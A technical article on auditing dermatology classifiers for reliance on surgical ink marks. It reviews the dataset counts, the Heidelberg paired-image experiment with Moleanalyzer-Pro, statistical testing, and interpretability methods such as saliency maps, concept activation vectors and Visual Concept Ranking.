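| | Melanomas with ink | Nevi with ink | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening clinic | 32 of 100 (32%) | 209 of 1,900 (11%) | 3.8 |
| Referral hospital | 45 of 900 (5%) | 22 of 1,100 (2%) | 2.6 |
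| Both together | 77 of 1,000 (7.7%) | 231 of 3,000 (7.7%) | 1.0 |

Doctors at both places mark melanomas more often than nevi. But the screening clinic marks a far larger share of its lesions and sees few melanomas, so when the images from both places are pooled, ink and diagnosis show no association.

A network trained on the pooled images could still learn to use the ink if it can tell the two sources apart, because once the source has its own weight in the sum, the best weight for ink is no longer zero. Telling the sources apart may be easy, since Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei cite earlier work in which networks readily distinguished camera models.

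The auditor can estimate that weight by combining the hospitals' tables with the Mantel–Haenszel formula. For each hospital, the auditor multiplies the marked melanomas by the unmarked nevi and divides by the number of images, then multiplies the marked nevi by the unmarked melanomas and divides by the same number. The combined odds ratio is the sum of the first results over all hospitals divided by the sum of the second. Here it is (27.1 + 24.3) / (7.1 + 9.4) = 3.1, which corresponds to an ink weight of about 1.1.

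The same calculation works for devices and years, if the archive records them. Where the device wasn't recorded, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used the image's dimensions in pixels, which ISIC had told them were a good proxy. Eight sizes covered 98% of their 2017 and 2020 images. They warn that this won't work for every dataset and recommend recording the device when taking the picture.

Splitting the data also makes the counts very small. With eight devices, 52 marked melanomas would average six or seven per device. A single device's odds ratio would mean little, although the combined figure might still be useful.

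### Why other counts disagree

Two other datasets show a clearer link. Pfau and colleagues studied 12,563 clinical images, all with diagnoses confirmed under the microscope, and found ink on 58% of melanomas and 48% of nevi. Agarwal and colleagues used 1,467 dermoscopic images from the ISIC 2020 set, a third of them melanomas. Among the 10% of images that best matched "marker", 45% were malignant, compared with 32% of the rest. That top 10% therefore included about 13% of the melanomas and 8% of the benign lesions.

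| Count | Images | What it counts as ink | Melanomas | Benign lesions | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg team | ISIC Archive, before the 2020 set | Ink marks | 2.4% | 2.3% (nevi) | 1.04 |
| Pfau and colleagues | Clinical images from several sources | More than 100 ink pixels | 58% | 48% (nevi) | 1.5 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Part of ISIC 2020 | Top tenth for "marker" | about 13% | about 8% | 1.7 |

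The odds ratio is the fairest column to compare because it does not depend on how many melanomas the researchers included. Agarwal and colleagues kept two benign images for each melanoma. With the same odds ratio, their melanoma rates of 45% and 32% would be about 2.9% and 1.7% in the full ISIC 2020 set, where only 1.8% of lesions are melanomas.

Ink is common in the clinical images because doctors used it to mark biopsy sites, and every lesion was biopsied. It appeared on 74% of basal cell carcinomas, the most common skin cancer, and on 76% of actinic keratoses, which are rough patches of sun-damaged skin. Across the whole collection, 66% of lesions had ink, a higher rate than for melanomas. In these images, ink is therefore evidence for melanoma when the alternative is a nevus, but evidence against it when the alternative is a basal cell carcinoma. An audit should compare the same groups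 that the classifier has to separate.

Pfau and colleagues also checked whether the appearance of the ink mattered. They trained a network on marked images in which they had replaced everything except the ink with a uniform colour. Its accuracy was 28%, no better than always choosing the most common diagnosis. The size, shape and colour of the marks apparently had little relation to the diagnosis, so a count of marked and unmarked images probably captures most of the link between ink and diagnosis. However, their published table pools images from their own institution and three outside collections, so some of the gap between melanomas and nevi could reflect differences between the sources.

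The disagreement between the two ISIC figures is harder to explain. Doctors may have marked lesions more selectively in the 2020 images, where most of the benign lesions had not been biopsied. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also report that artefacts were more common in the 2017 and 2020 competition sets than in those of other years. But the "marker" ranking may also pick up rulers, and it always puts a tenth of the images in the top group, however many contain ink. If doctors measured suspicious lesions more often, rulers alone could account for the 1.7. Checking this would require counting how many of the roughly 147 top images contain ink. When Agarwal and colleagues described their melanoma classifier in words, "marker" also had a positive weight, 0.11, but that weight may reflect rulers too.

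Bissoto, Valle and Avila described the correlations between their seven artefacts and malignancy as "modest". They showed these as circles in a chart and did not give the percentages of melanomas and benign lesions that were marked. A modest correlation is less reassuring when the artefact is rare, because the odds ratio, which determines the ink weight, can still be large. If 6% of melanomas and 2% of nevi have ink and the two groups are equally large, the correlation coefficient is only 0.10, but the odds ratio is 3.1.

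*OASIS*, by Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, lists 9,810 images that Pewton and Yap labelled in 2022 for borders, hair, measuring devices, air pockets and "clinical markings". That is nearly four times the 2,594 images that Bissoto, Valle and Avila labelled. The list does not divide the markings by diagnosis. At the rate of the Heidelberg count, about 230 of the 9,810 images would show ink.

### Training with the lesion erased

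An audit can also test whether anything outside the lesion predicts the diagnosis, without looking for a particular artefact. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues did this by hiding the lesion in both training and test images in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019). They first blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible. Next they covered it with a black box that hid the outline too. Finally they enlarged the box until it covered about 70% of a typical image, which hid the size of all but the largest lesions. They trained a separate network for each version, using the 2,594 ISIC images and 872 Atlas images that the 2020 study later labelled.

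That later study also replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images, so that every picture had the same background. The AUCs for both experiments were:

| What the researchers hid | ISIC | ISIC, same background in every image | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 |
| Inside of the lesion | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 |
| Lesion and outline | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 |
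| About 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 |

The network still reached an AUC of 0.711 with no lesion in view. When the researchers trained it on completely black images as a check, the AUC fell to 0.50. They point out that 157 dermatologists averaged 0.67 on a benchmark of 100 dermoscopic images, but the comparison is loose because those were different images.

The position and size of the black box account for nearly half of the network's improvement over guessing. When every image had the same background, the box was the only remaining difference, and the network still reached 0.598, compared with 0.711 with the real background. The rest of the improvement came from that background, which includes artefacts as well as skin. In 2019 the researchers thought it unlikely that the skin at the edges held medical information, because none of the standard diagnostic checklists use it. The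 2020 paper treats it as more plausible that healthy skin around a lesion gives legitimate context.

Ink was certainly available to the network. Bissoto, Valle and Avila found that a classifier could still detect it with an AUC of 0.814 when a box covered 90% of the image. But the presence of ink helps with diagnosis only to the extent that ink is more common in one diagnosis than the other. If a classifier detected ink perfectly and used only its presence to identify melanoma, its AUC would be 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of melanomas that are marked and the share of benign lesions that are. The shares from the Heidelberg count give an AUC of 0.5005. An AUC of 0.711 from ink alone would require the marked share to be 42 percentage points higher among melanomas than among benign lesions.

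Nauta and colleagues found coloured patches in 46% of benign ISIC images and no malignant ones, so detecting patches alone would give an AUC of 0.73. The Atlas contains no patches, yet the network trained on ISIC reached an AUC of 0.715 there with most of the image hidden. It reached 0.641 when every image had the same background, so much of that performance did not depend on patches or ink.

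## Testing a finished classifier with marked and unmarked images of the same lesion

A tester can measure how ink affects a classifier's output by giving it two images of the same lesion, one marked and one unmarked, and comparing the scores. Counting the inked images in a training set shows only what the classifier could have learned from them. The comparison doesn't require access to the weights or training images, so it also works on commercial devices for which these are secret.

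### The Heidelberg experiment

The experiment in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* came about because dermatologists in Heidelberg happened to notice that ink beside a mole seemed to raise its score from Moleanalyzer-Pro, the classifier they were using to follow up patients' moles. The German company FotoFinder sells the classifier, whose network was trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images.

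Between August and November 2018, the team photographed 107 nevi, drew on the skin beside each one with a gentian violet pen and photographed them again. They also took pictures of 23 melanomas and added the ink with software.

The team had used real ink for the nevi and digital ink for the melanomas, which could have distorted the comparison, so they checked whether both affected the device's scores in the same way. For 20 nevi, they compared an unmarked picture, one with real ink and one with digital ink. The mean score rose from 0.15 without ink to 0.59 with real ink and 0.52 with digital ink. Twenty nevi are too few to rule out a modest difference between the effects of the two inks.

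| | Unmarked | With ink |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 84.1% (76.0–89.8%) | 45.8% (36.7–55.2%) |
| False alarms among 107 nevi | 17 | 58 |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 95.7% (79–99.2%) | 100% (85.7–100%) |
| Missed melanomas among 23 | 1 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 |
| Mean score of the nevi | 0.16 | 0.54 |

The device still classified 49 of the 107 nevi as benign when there was ink beside them. In some of these images, the ink may not have affected the score. In others, the score may have started so low that even a strong effect left it below the threshold. In log-odds, a rise from 0.02 to 0.05 is about as large as a rise from 0.40 to 0.63, but only the second would cross a threshold of 0.5.

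Ink must have raised the log-odds of some nevi by more than those of some melanomas, since the same increase in log-odds for every lesion would have left the AUC unchanged. Among the 2,461 pairs formed by the 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, the nevus had the higher score in about 76 pairs without ink and about 192 with ink. Differences between the marks could account for part of this, since hand-drawn lines vary in size and position and the melanomas had digital ink. The result would also fit the team's suggestion that the network gives weight to ink only in combination with certain features of the lesion.

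Two other results suggest that the ink caused the false alarms. Saliency maps highlighted the marks, and most of the false alarms disappeared when the team cropped the images to the lesion.

### What this would mean in a clinic

Suppose a clinic uses the device on 1,000 lesions, of which 20 are melanomas. Without ink, the device would detect 19 of the melanomas and raise about 156 false alarms among the 980 benign lesions, so about one alarm in nine would be for a melanoma. With ink beside every lesion, it would detect all 20 melanomas but raise about 531 false alarms, so about one alarm in 28 would be for a melanoma.

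These figures are uncertain because they come from only 107 nevi. The confidence intervals for specificity correspond to 100 to 235 false alarms without ink and 439 to 620 with it, so the two ranges are far apart despite the uncertainty.

Most clinics would not mark every lesion. If doctors marked a tenth of the benign ones, there would be about 193 false alarms, 37 more than with no ink. A manager who looked only at the total might miss the increase, but among the 98 people with a marked benign lesion, about 53 would get a false alarm instead of 16. The real figures for this group could be worse, because doctors tend to mark suspicious-looking moles, which probably score higher than the average mole even without ink.

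### Limits of the experiment

Nobody had examined the nevi under a microscope, so a few could have been early melanomas. That makes both specificity figures less certain, but it can't explain the gap between them, because both sets of pictures showed the same lesions.

The 23 melanomas provide very little information about how ink affects sensitivity. The device had already flagged 22 of them without ink, most with scores near the top of the scale, so adding ink could increase the number detected by only one. Measuring how much ink inflates a classifier's sensitivity would require melanomas that are hard for the classifier to detect.

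Most of the patients had fair skin, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would be smaller on dark skin, where violet ink stands out less. Some of the researchers had ties to FotoFinder, but this is less of a concern because the results were unfavourable to the company's product.

Two photographs of the same mole never match exactly, even without ink, because the angle, the pressure on the skin and the focus vary a little. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* reports that research networks gave inconsistent predictions for repeated photographs taken in the same setting. Simple changes such as rotating the picture led to false positives or false negatives for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set. The Heidelberg team compared unmarked, marked and cropped pictures but had no second set of unmarked photographs, so their design doesn't separate the effect of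 ink from this ordinary variation.

For a later poster from the same department, *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues ran Moleanalyzer-Pro on 2,744 images of 385 lesions, photographed repeatedly at two zoom levels and in different rotations. Between images of the same lesion, the score changed by 0.102 on average and the classification changed 7.5% of the time.

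At that rate, about 8 of the 107 nevi would have changed category on a second photograph without any ink. Some would have changed from benign to malignant and others from malignant to benign, so the number of false alarms should have stayed about the same. In the ink experiment, it rose by 41. The network may have changed between the two studies, but ordinary variation could explain this rise only if the network had been far less consistent in 2018 and most of the changes had been from benign to malignant.

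### Later versions and scale bars

The 2018 result applies to one version of the software, which FotoFinder has since updated. The user manual, *Moleanalyzer pro* (FotoFinder, 2024), covers version 6.1 onwards. No published study seems to have repeated the ink experiment on a later version. Zimmermann and colleagues measured a specificity of 87.8% and a sensitivity of 91.9% on their first image of each lesion, but they did not test ink.

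The closest study to a retest used scale bars, the small rulers that some dermatoscopes leave in the picture. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested a network that had by then been trained on more than 150,000 images. They used software to add scale bars from six manufacturers to pictures of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas. These were probably the lesions from the ink experiment, since the numbers match and both studies have the same trial registration number. If so, the network had changed, because on pictures with no added artefact it now gave 13 false alarms instead of 17 and missed three melanomas instead of one.

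Four of the six scale bars significantly reduced specificity, from 87.9% to between 43.9% and 0%. With the worst one, the device classified every nevus as malignant. The other two had no significant effect. Pen marks vary even more than printed rulers, so a device that passes a test with a thin violet line could still fail with a thick black circle.

In the scale-bar study, four bars lowered specificity, but only two bars significantly reduced the AUC, to 0.848 and 0.520. At least two bars therefore increased false alarms without significantly affecting the AUC.

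So a later version, trained on more images, was still vulnerable to marks beside the lesion. This is not direct evidence about ink, because FotoFinder could have fixed the ink problem without fixing this one. Someone would have to repeat the ink test on the later version to find out.

### Adding ink to pictures for research classifiers

Researchers who build their own networks can add artefacts to thousands of public images. They can also train several networks on the same pictures and compare how each reacts.

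In 2022, Katsch, Rinner and Tschandl used templates to add artefacts to images in *Comparison of convolutional neural network architectures for robustness against common artefacts*. According to Sizikova and colleagues, the Katsch tool adds bubbles, rulers and ink cut by hand from real dermoscopic images in Photoshop. Katsch and colleagues trained three types of network on HAM10000. ResNet-34 gives one answer for the whole image, like the classifiers described so far. Faster R-CNN names the lesion and draws a box around it, and Mask R-CNN also outlines it pixel by pixel.

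The performance measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, and a larger area is better. When every test image had an added artefact, the area fell by 0.030 for ResNet-34, 0.045 for Faster R-CNN and 0.011 for Mask R-CNN.

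These losses can't be compared directly with the Heidelberg result, although they look small beside it. The figures combine all the artefacts, so they do not show how much ink contributed. Like the AUC, the area depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss false alarms at a fixed threshold.

Katsch and colleagues also found that the change in performance became statistically significant only when at least 40% of the test images had an added artefact. Ordinary test sets have ink in far fewer images. If 2.3% of the nevi in a test set were marked, as in the ISIC Archive, and ink had the same effect as in Heidelberg, the measured specificity would fall from 84.1% to 83.2%. Few developers would investigate a drop that small. Paired images avoid this problem because the tester decides how many lesions have ink.

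In another part of the study, Katsch and colleagues added artefacts only to the training images of certain classes, which made the networks perform worse. This agrees with the results of the coloured-patch experiment and of Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's networks, which were trained on an exaggerated link between ink and melanoma.

Pasted marks can look artificial. Jin and Ghassemi (2025), in *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, instead used a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into realistic images step by step, to insert one artefact at a time into existing pictures. This gave them pairs with and without the artefact. They worked with three public collections (ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2). The classifiers were more sensitive to ink, rulers and patches than to the other artefacts.

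Jin and Ghassemi used public images, so a network may become somewhat sensitive to ink even if it is not trained on undisclosed images like those used for the Heidelberg device. But a ranking of artefacts does not measure how many of a clinic's decisions ink would change. The three collections also provide less independent evidence than three large, separate ones would, because ISIC 2018 and HAM10000 overlap and PH2 is small.

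Another weakness of generated pairs is that the program may change more than the mark. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, though not for ink. Their diffusion model generates skin images and has a separate control for each of seven features on a dermoscopy checklist. A second network estimated how much of each feature the images contained. When the researchers turned up only the pigmentation control, the second network's estimate of pigmentation rose by 3.2 standard deviations, but its estimate of blue-whitish veil, a hazy blue area that can be a sign of melanoma, rose by 7.2.

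A program that adds violet ink could have a similar side effect and make the lesion slightly bluer. The melanoma score would then rise because of the lesion's color, not the ink. Rahman and colleagues generated whole pictures, whereas Jin and Ghassemi changed existing ones, which may cause fewer side effects. A tester can reduce the risk further by copying only the generated ink pixels into the original photograph, so that the lesion stays unchanged.

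Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 networks on randomly shuffled diagnoses. These networks could not have learned what a melanoma looks like, but some still showed statistically significant responses to the edits. The real melanoma classifiers responded to the pigmentation control about four times as strongly as the shuffled networks, after adjusting for differences in the spread of each network's scores. A significant change in score is therefore weak evidence that a network learned a link with melanoma. Researchers need to compare the size of the change with that in a network that can't have learned such a link.

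### How to run a paired test

The most convincing pairs are photographs of real lesions with real ink, as in the nevus half of the Heidelberg experiment. The tester photographs each lesion twice before marking it, to see how much the score varies without ink. The surgical appointment is a good time to photograph melanomas, because the surgeon will usually mark the skin anyway and someone can take the unmarked pictures first.

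Testing several ink colours on real skin is awkward because surgical ink is hard to remove. A practical compromise is to use real ink for the main comparison and software for the variations, and to make both versions for some lesions to check that they have similar effects. Software can place the same mark in every picture, but it does not reproduce how light falls on skin and ink together. Sizikova and colleagues make this criticism of hairs added to skin images. Their simulator avoids the problem by placing artefacts in a virtual scene before creating the picture, but ink is not one of its five artefacts.

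A full set for one lesion could look like this:

| Picture | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Unmarked | Baseline |
| Unmarked, photographed again | Shows the ordinary variation in the score |
| Violet mark | Main test |
| Blue mark and black mark | Cover other common pens |
| Green mark of the same shape | Shows whether any coloured mark has the effect |
| Brown mark of the same shape | Shows whether resemblance to pigment has the effect |

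Violet should be tested first because gentian violet is the usual surgical dye, although *DermArtifactDB*, a dataset of labelled artefacts in public dermoscopic images, describes ink marks as typically blue or black. The green mark is a control, since surgeons rarely use green and skin lesions are rarely green. If violet raises the score and green does not, the network is responding to the colour. If both raise it equally, the network is probably responding to any unfamiliar object near the lesion.

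The brown mark helps answer a question the Heidelberg experiment left open: whether the network learned a link between ink and melanoma or merely mistakes ink for pigment. If a brown mark raises the score as much as a violet one, the network is more likely mistaking ink for pigment. The comparison is imperfect because violet could also resemble the blue-gray pigment of some melanomas. A developer who can train new networks can test this better by training one on images without ink and checking whether violet marks still raise its scores.

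The tester should also vary the ink's distance from the lesion and the amount of ink, changing one at a time. For example, the tester could place a short line 2 mm from the edge of the lesion, then the same line at 5 mm, then a line twice as long at 2 mm. Because a convolutional network can detect ink anywhere in the image, the amount may well matter more than the position. The mark must never cover any part of the lesion, or the score could change because the ink hid something important.

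These variations produce many comparisons, and a few will look significant by chance. The tester should choose the main comparison in advance, such as a violet line of a fixed size against no mark, and treat the rest as exploratory.

#### Counting the changes

The usual test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test. It ignores the lesions that stay in the same category and asks whether the changes go in one direction more often than the other. Let *b* be the number of nevi that change from benign to malignant when there is ink, and *c* the number that change from malignant to benign. If ink had no effect, *b* and *c* would be about equal. The test statistic is

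*χ*² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When there are fewer than about 25 changes in total, an exact version of the test is safer.

The Heidelberg totals show how this works, even without the individual results. False alarms rose from 17 to 58, so *b* − *c* must be 41. If none of the original 17 false alarms disappeared, *b* is 41, *c* is 0 and the statistic is 41. If all 17 disappeared and 58 new ones appeared, the statistic is 41² / 75 = 22.4, the lowest possible value. A value at least that large would occur by chance only about twice in a million experiments.

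A significant result doesn't show how large the effect is, so the tester should also report the share of decisions that flip. That share depends heavily on the denominator. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) added a black frame to pictures of 884 lesions, and 197 of them (22%) switched to malignant. But lesions that the network had already classified as malignant could not switch, so the share among those that could must have been higher. In Heidelberg, the device initially classified 90 nevi as benign, and between 41 and 58 of them (46% to 64%) changed to malignant.

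The share of classifications that flip also depends on the threshold and on how close the scores were to it, so the tester should report the change in log-odds for each lesion and the spread of those changes too. If the changes vary widely, the tester can look for features that the strongly affected lesions share.

#### How many lesions to test

The number of lesions needed depends on the smallest effect the tester wants to detect. Suppose a repeat photograph changes the classification of 7.5% of nevi, as for Moleanalyzer-Pro, with half of the changes in each direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity, the tester would need about 135 nevi for a fall of ten percentage points and about 390 for a fall of five. The 107 nevi in Heidelberg were more than enough to detect a fall of 38 points, but the test could easily have missed a fall of five, which would still mean 49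 extra false alarms in the clinic with 980 benign lesions.

These numbers assume one lesion per patient. Several moles on the same back share the same skin and often the same lighting, so they provide less information than the same number of moles from different people. The tester should include enough people with dark skin to analyse their results separately, and enough melanomas with scores near the threshold to show whether ink changes sensitivity.

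Developers who can train networks should check the test itself on two extra networks. They should train the first on images in which many melanomas but few nevi have ink, so that it is known to rely on ink. If the test finds no effect in this network, the test marks are too faint or too few. They should train the second on shuffled diagnoses to measure how much a network's output can change when it has learned no link between ink and melanoma.

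Each new version of a device needs the same test, because retraining changes the weights. Ideally, an independent group should keep the paired images private. If the manufacturer trained on them, the device could pass by recognising those pictures while still reacting to ink on new patients.

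## Looking inside a classifier for reliance on ink

A paired test can only check for reliance on a feature that someone already suspects. The Heidelberg dermatologists tested ink because they had noticed odd scores for marked moles, and a team that hasn't noticed anything odd has no reason to run the test. Another team may suspect ink but have only old photographs of marked melanomas, which nobody can photograph again without the ink because surgeons have removed them. In both cases it helps to examine how the network calculates the score from the image. Most methods for doing so need the network's weights, which the manufacturer has but a clinic that bought the device usually doesn't.

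### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each pixel by how strongly it influences the network's output. The simplest kind uses the input gradient. If *S* is the output and *x* is one of the pixel values, then

*saliency of x* = |∂*S* / ∂*x*|

For each pixel, the map shows how fast the output would change if that pixel's value changed slightly. The program computes this rate much as it computes slopes in training, but it holds the weights fixed and varies the pixels. The map uses the rate's absolute value, which discards the direction, so a bright spot may be raising the melanoma score or lowering it.

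Log-odds are a better choice for *S* than the score *p*. The slope of the score is the slope of the log-odds multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. The brightest pixels within one image are the same either way, but a map based on the score looks faint when the score is near 0 or 1, which makes comparisons between images unreliable.

In the Heidelberg experiment, the maps highlighted the ink marks. How much this explains depends on whether the maps differ between nevi whose scores jumped when the team added ink and nevi whose scores barely moved. If the maps shift to the ink in the first group but stay on the lesion in the second, the highlighting is associated with the rise in score. If they highlight the ink in both groups, the network detects it in both, and something else, perhaps the look of the lesion, determines whether the score rises.

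A saliency map can also highlight ink for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, describe earlier research in which many saliency methods produced maps that did not depend on the network's weights or on the diagnoses. Often the maps showed little more than the edges in the image, and a pen line on bare skin has very sharp edges. A developer can check for this by replacing the trained weights with random numbers, a few layers at a time, and redrawing the map. If the map hardly changes, it is not evidence of what the network learned.

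Young and colleagues ran this check on two more elaborate methods. Grad-CAM takes the grids of numbers from the last convolutional layer, weights each grid by how strongly the output depends on it, adds them up and keeps the positive values. Kernel SHAP estimates how much each part of the image contributes on average when combined with different sets of other parts, so it also shows whether a part counts for or against melanoma. Both methods passed, because their maps changed when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights.

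The researchers trained 30 networks on HAM10000 to distinguish melanomas from nevi, with a mean AUC of 0.85. They compared the maps of three networks with equal AUC, which differed by about 20% on a standard measure of image similarity. In their example, one network correctly identified a melanoma with 0.999 confidence, while another mistook a melanoma for a nevus with 0.996 confidence. The second network's map highlighted the dark corners of the picture. This shows that networks of the same design with the same AUC can differ in whether they use an artefact, so a reassuring map from one network is little evidence about another. The comparison did not test ink specifically.

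Most of the maps had no clear clinical meaning. For one nevus that all 30 networks misclassified, the Grad-CAM map covered almost the whole lesion. Young and colleagues suggest using such maps mainly as warnings, since a map that clearly highlights something irrelevant could be a reason to ignore that prediction. A map that stays on the lesion doesn't prove that the network uses medically relevant features.

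A gradient map can also miss ink that affects the classifier's output. Suppose a network adds 2.10 to the log-odds whenever it detects at least 100 violet pixels, and a picture contains 500. Changing any one pixel leaves at least 499, so the log-odds stay the same. The gradient is therefore zero over the whole mark, even though erasing the mark would lower the log-odds by 2.10.

Even an accurate saliency map shows only where the network is sensitive. If the map highlights a violet line, the network may be responding to the line's colour, darkness, shape or unfamiliarity. Janizek and colleagues note that saliency maps in general have this limitation, and that they are also poor at showing features with no particular location, such as the overall brightness of an image. Ink that has smeared into a faint violet tint across the skin could be hard to recognise on a map for the same reason.

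Ten thousand saliency maps are too many to inspect by eye. If the developer has outlines of the ink, such as those from the segmentation network that Pfau and colleagues trained, a program can calculate the ink's share of the total saliency and divide it by the ink's share of the image area. If ink covers 3% of the image and receives 30% of the saliency, the ratio is 10. Calculating the same ratio for a network with random weights shows how much of it is due to the ink's sharp edges.

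### Correlational concept audits

A concept audit gives its results in words instead of pixels. Kim, Gadgil and colleagues (2024), in *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)*, built one on their image-text model. The audit groups test images that look alike and finds the groups where the classifier makes more errors than average. It compares each of these with a similar-looking group where the classifier does well, then uses the image-text model to rank phrases, such as "purple pen", by how much better they match the error-prone images. If "purple pen" ranks near the top, ink may be causing the errors.

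The audit needs only the images, their diagnoses and the classifier's outputs, so a clinic could run it on a commercial device. Nobody has to suspect ink beforehand, as long as the list of phrases includes ink.

However, a correlational audit can wrongly suggest that a classifier relies on ink, for the same reason that it can wrongly suggest reliance on a hospital's marker on a chest X-ray. In the following invented example, the classifier doesn't use ink and labels 90% of melanomas and 15% of nevi as malignant, but doctors have marked a much larger share of the melanomas than of the nevi.

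| Images in the audit | Lesions | Called malignant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked melanomas | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Unmarked melanomas | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Marked nevi | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Unmarked nevi | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| All marked lesions | 80 | 57 | 71% |
| All unmarked lesions | 120 | 48 | 40% |

The classifier calls 71% of the marked lesions malignant and only 40% of the unmarked ones, because most of the marked lesions are melanomas.

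Comparing marked and unmarked lesions within each diagnosis removes the false link in this example. It would not work if doctors had marked the worst-looking melanomas and the worst-looking nevi, since those would get higher scores even without ink. Examining errors instead of answers, as MONET's audit does, has a similar weakness. If doctors tend to mark lesions that are hard to judge, the classifier will probably make more errors on marked lesions whether or not it uses the ink.

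### Concept activation vectors

For each image, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers, its activations. A *concept activation vector* is a direction in the space of these lists that corresponds to a human-named feature such as ink. One simple way to find it is to average the activations for marked images, subtract the average for unmarked images and rescale the result to length 1. Another is to train a linear classifier to distinguish marked from unmarked images by their activations, and to use its weights as the direction. (The same vector can help with repairing a network, which a later section covers.)

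The next step is to work out how the output would change if the activations moved a little in that direction. If *a* is the list of activations and *v* is the vector, this rate of change is the directional derivative:

*sensitivity to ink* = ∇*S*(*a*) · *v*

Here ∇*S*(*a*) lists how fast the output changes with each activation, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. If a layer has only two activations, ∇*S*(*a*) is (1.5, −0.5) and *v* is (0.8, 0.6), then the sensitivity is 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a step of 0.1 in the direction of ink raises the output by about 0.09.

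The images used to compute the vector can distort the result, although it should be less easily distorted than a plain correlation because the calculation uses the network's own response. For example, a layer might have one activation that is 1 for melanomas and 0 for nevi, and another that is 1 for ink and 0 for no ink, with the output depending only on the melanoma activation. If 80% of the marked images and 20% of the unmarked ones show melanomas, the difference between the average activations is (0.6, 1), which becomes (0.51, 0.86) when rescaled to length 1. The gradient of the output is (1, 0), so the calculated sensitivity to "ink" is 0.51, although the network ignores ink.

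If melanomas were equally common among the marked and unmarked images, the difference would be (0, 1) and the sensitivity would correctly be zero. Anyone building an ink vector should therefore balance the diagnoses between the two sets, or use marked and unmarked pictures of the same lesions.

### Searching thousands of concepts at once

Janizek and colleagues' method, Visual Concept Ranking, calculates such sensitivities for tens of thousands of words. They designed it for large multimodal models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The user shows the model an image of a skin lesion and asks whether the lesion is benign or malignant. The output *S* is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the word "malignant", averaged over the fragments into which the model splits the word.

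The method starts with a few hundred images and a list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English plus some dermatological terms. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, scores how well each image matches each word. For each word, a linear regression predicts these scores from the classifier's activations, and the regression weights, rescaled to length 1, become the word's concept activation vector. With thousands of activations and only hundreds of images, many sets of weights would fit equally well, so the regression uses a penalty on large weights to select one.

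The researchers average the directional derivative over all the images and repeat the procedure on resampled sets. They keep the words whose average differs from zero at a strict significance level, 0.0000025 for 20,000 words. This test is easier to pass than the threshold suggests because the resampled sets reuse the same images. With enough repetitions, even a very small sensitivity becomes significant if its direction is stable, so a high rank is more informative than significance alone.

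The search is fast enough to run even without a particular suspicion about the classifier. With 328 images, it took 60 to 90 seconds on a single graphics card, and testing 20,000 words instead of 500 added only 8 seconds.

#### Checking the method on simple shapes

To test the method where they knew the right answer, Janizek and colleagues trained models from the open OpenFlamingo family on drawings of simple shapes. They controlled how strongly features such as colour or shape correlated with the label, then measured how much each feature changed the model's output. Across 800 comparisons with the four-billion-parameter model, the correlation between the calculated sensitivity and the measured effect was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features, but there was no significant positive correlation for the other two, left versus right and top versus bottom.

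So the method may identify ink correctly, but it should not be used to find out whether the ink's position matters. Saliency maps are better for that.

A harder test reversed one feature's correlation with the label between training and audit. In training, the feature appeared in 10% of positive drawings and 90% of negative ones. In the audit, it appeared in 80% of positive drawings and 20% of negative ones. Another feature matched the label perfectly throughout. An equivalent test for ink would train a model on images from a hospital where doctors marked mostly nevi, then audit it on images from a hospital where they marked mostly melanomas.

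Visual Concept Ranking correctly gave the misleading feature a negative direction in 92% of 60 trials. A correlational method that used OpenCLIP's scores and the model's outputs, but nothing from inside the model, did so in 18%. That method resembles MONET's audit but is not identical to it. The researchers counted a negative direction as correct in every trial, although a model with a perfect feature available might have ignored the misleading one.

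When the audit drawings resembled the training drawings, the correlational method was slightly more accurate because it didn't have to estimate a vector from a few images. It loses this advantage when marking practices differ between the training and audit images, and an outside auditor often can't tell whether they do.

#### From "tattoo" to purple dots

The skin experiment began with an earlier finding about GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model. Without any examples in its prompt, GPT-4o classified skin lesions about equally well on light and dark skin. Adding example images with diagnoses made it more accurate on dark skin and less accurate on light skin. Outsiders can't see GPT-4o's activations, so Janizek and colleagues looked for an open model with the same behaviour. They found it in OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, which has about three billion parameters, and ran Visual Concept Ranking on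 that model using images from the DDI dataset.

The concepts that most increased the output for "malignant" included "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (spots caused by bleeding under the skin). At least one of these two concepts was significant for dark skin whether or not the prompt included examples, but for light skin only when it included none.

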